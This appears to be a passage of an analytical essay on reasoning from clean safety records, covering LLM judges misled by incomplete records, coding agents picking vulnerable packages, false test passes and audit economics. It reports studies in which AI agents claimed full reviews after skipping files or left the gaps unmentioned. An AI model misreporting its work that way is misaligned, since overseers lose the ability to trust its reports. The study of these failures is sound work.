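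The judge could also see a line from a record of replacements. Shah and colleagues had deleted half of the record's 48 entries. The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations without an entry each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | Record lists the old standard as "in force" | "No replacement recorded" | "In force", but in an unverified note | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
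|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. Even when the record used the true wording "no replacement recorded" instead of the false "in force", the judges missed most of the citations they had caught without the record.

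Suppose a judge is 90% sure from the texts that a standard is out of date. Because the record omits half of all replacements (*d* = 0.5), finding no entry should lower the judge's confidence only to 82%. The judge should think the standard is probably current only if *d* is above 0.89. The judges didn't know how many entries were missing, but they had to treat the record as nearly complete to let these citations pass.

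The warning restored most of the catches for three of the four judges, which looks like the human pattern of weighing scrutiny once somebody mentions it. But it also restored their false alarms. Shah and colleagues included 48 older standards that a newer one had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly called eight of these out of date with no record, none with the incomplete record, and eight again with the record and the warning. It seems to have switched from trusting the record to ignoring it, when it should have given the record some weight.

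Some judges may have noticed the conflict but had no way to report it. When Shah and colleagues added "the record conflicts with the evidence" to the list of possible findings, Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 citations, while the other three judges rarely or never did. Twenty-four citations are too few to rank the judges reliably.

AI models that look for flaws in code have a similar weakness. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) asked models whether a piece of code was vulnerable, with or without notes from an automated analyser. Shah and colleagues report that false assurances in the notes made the models miss flaws, and that instructions in the prompt didn't reliably correct this.

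### How coding agents choose packages

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 changes to the packages that software projects use. When AI agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with an already published vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. A safe version was available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. The agents introduced 924 vulnerable versions and fixed 826, while people introduced 659 and fixed 1,975. The agents and people may have had different tasks, so these figures don't directly compare their judgment.

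These figures cover only published vulnerabilities, so a package that nobody had examined counted as safe. Singla and colleagues propose a benchmark that would score agents partly on avoiding versions with known vulnerabilities. This requirement is sensible, but an agent could satisfy it by choosing obscure packages with no CVEs. A benchmark that also rewarded evidence of scrutiny would discourage this.

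Agents often fail to mention even publicly catalogued flaws. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested coding agents on projects that specified old versions of ten popular packages, each with a published CVE. For each package, the agent named the CVE in only two to six of 27 runs. Someone who treats the lack of a warning as evidence that a package is safe is therefore relying on a *d* of 7% to 22%.

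Part of the problem is that agents choose outdated package versions. *YUL* (2026) describes a tool that looks up each package in its registry and blocks any version except the latest. With the tool, agents ended up with the latest version in 39 of the 42 runs where Claude Opus had chosen an old one and 52 of the 54 where DeepSeek had.

Always picking the newest version is mostly an improvement, because that version usually includes the latest security fixes. But a version released this morning has had almost no exposure, so its lack of CVEs is no evidence that its new code is safe. An agent that picks it may be among the first to run into new flaws.

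### An operating system with a test that couldn't fail

Monperrus (2026), in *TinyMonOS*, describes a small operating system that Claude wrote in full, along with its build tools and tests. Monperrus found 113 defects in the system that Claude had fixed during development, 45 of which had produced no error message. Another 12 were in the tests and the scripts around them.

The test program skipped one test because the agent hadn't recorded what result to expect. Another test passed even though the multiplication instruction it relied on was broken. This test used multiplication to work out where in memory to store a list of numbers, and again to find them. Both calculations went wrong in the same way, so the numbers came back correctly.

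The defect appeared when a program had to read a list placed in memory by Linux rather than by the agent's own code. Repeating the original test would not have revealed it.

In other cases the agent ran commands that printed a success message, such as "IDENTICAL", even after an earlier step had failed. Monperrus reports that these messages misled the agent while it was diagnosing a problem, and calls a false pass the most dangerous output a test can give, "because the agent trusts it".

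The agent eventually noticed the problem when it saw an error message directly above a success message, and it then ran each step separately to check. It also found the skipped test, because the test program had printed a line saying so, and discovered why the memory test had passed. But it never improved the memory test, which could still miss the same kind of defect. This was a single session with one model, so it can't show how often agents accept false passes.

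### A direct test

None of these experiments gives an AI model the same clean record while varying only how hard people have looked for defects. Shah and colleagues come closest, but they varied how they presented the record and whether they warned that it was incomplete, not how much was missing.

A direct test would be simple to run. Researchers could describe a library with no CVEs, invented so that the model can't rely on prior knowledge of it. They would tell the model that 40% of similar libraries have a serious defect, give a different *d* each time, and ask for the chance that this library has one. According to the formula for silence, the answer should be 40% if nobody has looked, 25% if *d* is 0.5 and 6% if *d* is 0.9.

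The results are easiest to judge as odds. If *p* is the prior probability,

ln(odds of a defect after silence) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + ln(1 − *d*)

A graph of the model's log odds against ln(1 − *d*) should therefore be a straight line with a slope of 1. A slope near 0 would mean that the level of scrutiny doesn't affect the model's answers. Answers that stayed near 5% would then mean that the model treats any clean record as good evidence of safety, and answers that stayed at 40% would mean that the record has no effect.

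Researchers could then replace the numbers with descriptions, such as "one volunteer spent an afternoon reading the code" or "three firms have audited it". A model might apply a formula correctly when given a figure for *d*, but fail to treat an afternoon's reading as weak evidence.

The most realistic version of the test would not mention scrutiny. An agent would choose between two libraries, with tools to search a vulnerability database and look up past audits, and researchers would count how often it checked the audits before choosing. In some trials the database search would be broken and return no results for any library. A careful agent could discover this by searching for a library with a well-known flaw. Giving people the same tasks would show whether they are more likely than agents to check.

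## Acting on a silent record

A person or an AI agent who finds no reported failures of something still has to decide whether to accept it as it is, get it scrutinized further, or use it in a way that limits the damage if it fails.

### A procedure

Suppose a coding agent wants to add a library that opens image files sent in by strangers, and the vulnerability catalogue lists nothing for it. The agent, or the person supervising it, can work through six steps:

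1. Name the failure that matters. Here it is an attacker taking over the server with a specially made image, so years without complaints about wrong colours have little bearing on it.
2. Set a prior from similar things. If 4 of 10 comparable libraries turned out to have such a flaw when experts examined them, *p* is about 0.4.
3. Estimate *d* as a range. The history of similar libraries might suggest that 20% to 60% of such flaws would have come to light by now, provided that the project's reporting channel works.
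4. Allow for a blind detector. If there is a 10% chance that nobody reads the project's reports, multiply both ends of the range by 0.9, which gives 0.18 to 0.54.
5. Compute the chance of a defect at both ends. Bayes' rule gives 35% for the lower *d* and 23% for the higher one.
6. Compare the costs of accepting the library, looking further and limiting its use.

If the agent would do the same thing at 23% as at 35%, it doesn't need a better estimate of *d*. The prior can matter more. With a *p* of 0.1, the same range of *d* gives a 5% to 8% chance of a defect, so in this example choosing the wrong comparison libraries would do more harm than a vague *d*.

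### Reporting a search that found nothing

If the agent reports only "no vulnerabilities found", nobody else can estimate *d* from its work. It could write this instead:

> I searched the CVE catalogue and the project's issue tracker for version 2.3 and found no flaw that lets an image run code. The same search found a known flaw in an older version. I read 50 of the 212 matching issues and none of the source code. I would have missed any flaw that nobody has reported, or that somebody fixed without publishing an advisory.

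The agent may not know that there were 212 issues. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) points out that many search tools cut off their results without showing how much they left out. In that case the agent should report that it doesn't know how many issues it missed.

Agents often leave such gaps out of their reports. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on five reviewing jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, with defects planted in the files. It asked each agent to explain how it had scoped its review, then compared the agent's report with a log of the files it had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap.

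| What the agent did | Planted defects it missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 42% |
| Skipped files and claimed a full review | 58% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 77% |

The agents that admitted skipping files missed the most, but their readers knew not to rely on the review. A clean report lowers the chance of a defect from 40% to 18% if the agent opened every file, but only to 28% if it falsely claimed a full review. Someone who reads only the report can't tell the last two cases apart.

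The rates may be lower for ordinary work, because Smyth and colleagues designed demanding jobs after finding that simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims. Still, the remedy is simple. A program can list the files an agent opened, so nobody has to rely on the agent's own account.

An agent can also search honestly and miss a lot. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) asked agents to find every relevant document in large collections, such as all the medical papers that report a particular drug reaction. Claude Opus 5.5 found 82% of the relevant documents on average, and two OpenAI models found 63% and 70%. All three did very well when they had to judge only 100 documents, so the main difficulty was searching. The OpenAI models also found a smaller share as the collections grew, so a *d* measured in a small trial is too high for a big search. A much weaker model found 81% when a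 fixed program made it read every document, and it used fewer tokens than Opus 5.5.

### When another audit is worth buying

In an earlier example, a library with no reported failures had a 0.57 chance of a defect if hardly anyone had examined it and a 0.13 chance if people had examined it closely. Suppose an undetected defect costs 100 and an audit costs 15. Suppose also that the audit finds 70% of defects, independently of earlier checks, and that the developer can fix them at no extra cost.

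Without an audit, the expected cost for the little-examined library is 57. An audit lowers it to about 32, which is 15 for the audit plus 0.57 × 0.3 × 100 for the defects it misses. For the closely examined library, an audit raises the expected cost from 13 to 19. Even a perfect audit wouldn't be worth buying for that library, because it would cost 15 and save at most 13.

In general, an audit is worth buying if

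*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is now the chance of a defect after the silence, *e* is the share of defects the audit finds, *L* is the loss from an unfound defect and *C* is the price of the audit. With these figures, *p* has to be above 0.21. The image library's range of 23% to 35% lies entirely above that, so an audit beats simply accepting the library, though only just at the lower end.

The same rule can be used to decide when to stop auditing. A clean audit lowers the chance of a defect in the little-examined library from 0.57 to 0.28, which is still high enough to justify another independent audit. If that is clean too, the chance falls to 0.11 and a third isn't worth the money. But a second team may well use the same tools as the first. If it would find only 35% of the defects that the first team missed, the second audit would save 10 on average, which is less than its cost of 15.

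Limiting the library's use may be better than either accepting or auditing it. Suppose the developer can run it in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that costs 5 to set up and in which a defect would cost only 20.

| | Little-examined library | Closely examined library |
|---|---|---|
| Accept it | 57 | 13 |
| Audit it | 32 | 19 |
| Put it in a sandbox | 16 | 8 |

The sandbox is the best choice for both libraries here, and it has the added advantage of depending little on *d*. If it slowed the program enough to cost 25 instead of 5, the audit would be better for the little-examined library and acceptance for the other.

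AI models don't seem to follow this kind of calculation closely, even when they describe their decisions that way. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026), four models chose whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a system. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure lost 150 and cancelling earned nothing. If every overlooked problem caused a failure, inspecting would be worth 15 points when the chance of a problem was 10% and 105 points when it was 70%. But that increase in risk raised the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points.

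The models responded much more to the severity of a possible problem, which is sensible, and to the number of points required to inspect the evidence. In a smaller set of scenarios, every model always inspected when no points were required. When inspection required 60 points, Claude Opus 4.8 still inspected 72% of the time, but o3 only 18%. Tafveez had chosen these scenarios partly because models had inspected less often in them earlier, so the drop may be smaller elsewhere. Someone who wants an agent to check for audits should therefore make checking free or give the agent a rule for when to check.

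### Starting small

Some failures appear only when a product is in use, so audits alone cannot rule them out. A company can release the product to a few users, wait, and expand the release if nothing goes wrong. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calls this "confidence bootstrapping" and calculates how much expansion a clean record can justify.

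Suppose a company is 90% sure that its self-driving vehicles have no dangerous design fault. The vehicles complete 100 vehicle-months without an accident, and the company wants to run them for another 500. The method, a form of conservative Bayesian inference, assumes the worst case that fits what the company knows. Here, that is a fault that gave the vehicles about a 70% chance of getting through the first 100 vehicle-months without an accident. A much more serious fault would probably have caused an accident already, and a much less serious one probably won't cause one soon.

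In that case, the clean record lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 7%. Faulty vehicles would have a 0.7⁵, or 17%, chance of running for the next 500 months without an accident. The overall chance of an accident in that time is therefore 7% × 83%, or about 6%. If the company can accept that risk, it can run the vehicles for another 500 months, five times as long as it has so far.

Much of this confidence comes from the starting figure of 90%. If the company wants a 95% chance of no accident but starts out only 82% sure that there is no fault, it can justify only as much further operation as it has already completed. If it starts out 50% sure, it can justify only a fifth of that amount.

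A clean record also justifies a shorter period of further operation when the fleet is growing. With a fixed number of vehicles, one clean year would justify five more years of operation. If the company adds vehicles at a constant rate, it justifies only about another year and a half, because far more vehicles are on the road. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month. The period for which it can be confident drops to 10 months. Adding three a month for the first year instead keeps that period at 15 months or more, which gives the company longer to notice a problem and stop.

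The method assumes that the vehicles and their use will not change, and that somebody would notice any accident. A single accident removes all the confidence the method can provide, because that confidence depends on the possibility that there is no fault at all.

These conditions are hard to meet for AI models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release and restricted access among the ways to release a model. But developers update models often, and invited users may not behave like the attackers who arrive once anyone can sign up.

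### Who has to prove what

Tuzet describes two arguments about silicone breast implants, one that they are safe because nobody has proved them unsafe, and the other that they are unsafe because nobody has proved them safe. Both are bad arguments about whether the implants are actually safe. But a regulator still has to decide what doctors may do until there is proof, and Tuzet sees a rule about the burden of proof as a decision about what people should treat as true.

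People who favour precaution want the supporters of an untested product to show that it is safe. Their best argument is that some harms can't be undone, and that a product's maker usually knows the most about it and can test it most cheaply. They can also point out that even careful checks fail. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where assessment before use went badly wrong. If a thorough assessment can miss a fatal flaw, a product that nobody has assessed deserves even less trust.

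Others would rely on a track record. Years of use expose a product to conditions that no laboratory test included, and if people would have noticed and reported failures, the lack of reports is evidence of safety. ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of car electronics, allows "proven-in-use" arguments about existing software, as Salako and Muhammad note. Supporters of this view also object to doubts that nothing could settle, because if no test result would make someone less worried about a product, the lack of tests can't be the reason for the worry.

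That objection is correct, but it doesn't refute the position of a sceptic who is unpersuaded by more tests because the detector may be unable to detect failures. Such a sceptic should be able to name a different test that would help, such as planting a defect to see whether the detector finds it. Similarly, someone who relies on a track record should be able to describe how a failure would have reached the record.

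Each side also risks a different mistake. Too much precaution means rejecting sound products, which leaves people without them or still using something worse, while too much trust in track records means accepting defective ones. If accepting a defective product does 100 units of harm and rejecting a sound one does *B* units, accepting is better when the chance of a defect is below *B*/(*B* + 100). The right burden of proof therefore depends on the product. For a minor convenience with a *B* of 10, the limit is about 9%, so even the closely examined library, at 13%, would fail. For a medicine that patients badly need, *B* might be 100 and the limit 50%.

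Regulators have settled on different rules. Bishop and colleagues report that Western aviation authorities accept evidence of good development practice in place of statistical proof that software is free of dangerous design faults. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both good practice and independent checks, including statistical testing. The nuclear approach is more convincing because it uses more than one kind of evidence, but it is also easier to apply in a nuclear plant, where each protective system usually has a less extreme reliability target than an airliner's software.

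The cost of auditing is another reason to put the burden on makers. An audit of the closely examined library wasn't worth 15 to one buyer. If two buyers share it, each pays 7.5 and cuts its expected loss from unfound defects by about 9, so both gain. With thousands of buyers, the audit is worth far more than it costs, but each buyer would prefer somebody else to pay. A company that sells the library can spread the cost over all its customers. Volunteers who give software away have no sales to recover the cost from, so the large companies that depend on free software are better placed to pay.

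### Rewarding people who look

A maker may also have good reasons not to look. Suppose a defect in the little-examined library costs 100, of which the maker bears 20 and its users bear the rest. An audit would cost the maker 15 and save it only 8 on average, so it won't buy one, even though the average saving for the maker and users together would be 40. If a regulator fines the maker 10 for any defect the maker finds and reports, the maker's average saving falls to 4. The fine, like the legal risk of keeping a record of harms, discourages the maker from looking for defects and reporting them.

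Aviation provides some evidence that people respond to such penalties. In 1998 a Delta airliner at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport abandoned its take-off because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three air traffic controllers to court. According to Moxon, writing for the aviation news service FlightGlobal, controllers then filed half as many incident reports, even though the court didn't punish the three.

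In 1997, a freedom of information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of reports. The next year it received half as many as in 1996, according to the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007). A law passed in 2001 made reporting compulsory but banned the authority from disclosing reports and protected people from prosecution based on them. A paper published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, describes "a clear improvement in reporting" after two years.

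These are before-and-after comparisons, and other changes may have contributed. The Danish law also changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from protecting people who report and how much from requiring them to report. But the Danish case does show that public access can conflict with reporting. Opening the reports to the public was meant to reveal more about safety, but people soon filed fewer of them. Confidential reports let the authority fix more problems, although passengers have to trust it to do so.

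Organisations can still publish how hard they looked for failures without revealing who reported what. A developer could list the hours, methods and untested areas beside each clean result. This gives testers credit for effort as well as for a good outcome, but only if somebody checks the figures. Unchecked statements of effort can be false, as they were with the agents that claimed full reviews they hadn't done.

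Another option is to pay outsiders who find flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) cites earlier studies in which such rewards, known as bug bounties, increased the number of reported vulnerabilities, often for less money than in-house security work. Bounties can also bring in more bad reports, as curl's maintainers found before they ended their payments.

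Piao and colleagues examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. The policies rarely accepted reports of jailbreaks (27%) or hallucinations, meaning invented facts (17%). Yet most of the public AI incidents they examined concerned harmful or false content. A company can therefore reward people for reporting flaws and still hear little about the failures that most often reach the news.

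Outside testers also risk losing access. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Companies' terms of service banned much of what a tester needs to do, such as trying to get past a model's safeguards. Other researchers told Longpre and colleagues that some chose less sensitive problems as a result. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their informal sample leaves out people who were too worried to begin, so the full effect of these rules is hard to know.

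Longpre and colleagues propose that companies promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow their rules for disclosing flaws. Companies would also promise not to suspend these people's accounts. To support the second promise, either a university or other independent body would approve researchers beforehand, or the company would run an open appeals process for those it suspends by mistake. Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals would not gain legal protection by posing as researchers, because the protection would depend on what people did and illegal acts would stay illegal.

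*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that companies can make such promises by contract, so they don't have to wait for a law. OpenAI extended its legal protection to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal. This shows a company can be persuaded to change its policy, but not that the change led to more discoveries. The best evidence that protection increases reporting still comes from aviation.

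Even a protected tester needs somewhere to send a report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. A tester may also have to report a flaw separately to each company whose models it affects. The paper's own system lets someone send one form to several developers and databases. Any organisation that runs a reporting channel can test it by having someone submit a known flaw under another name and seeing whether the report reaches the people who could fix it.
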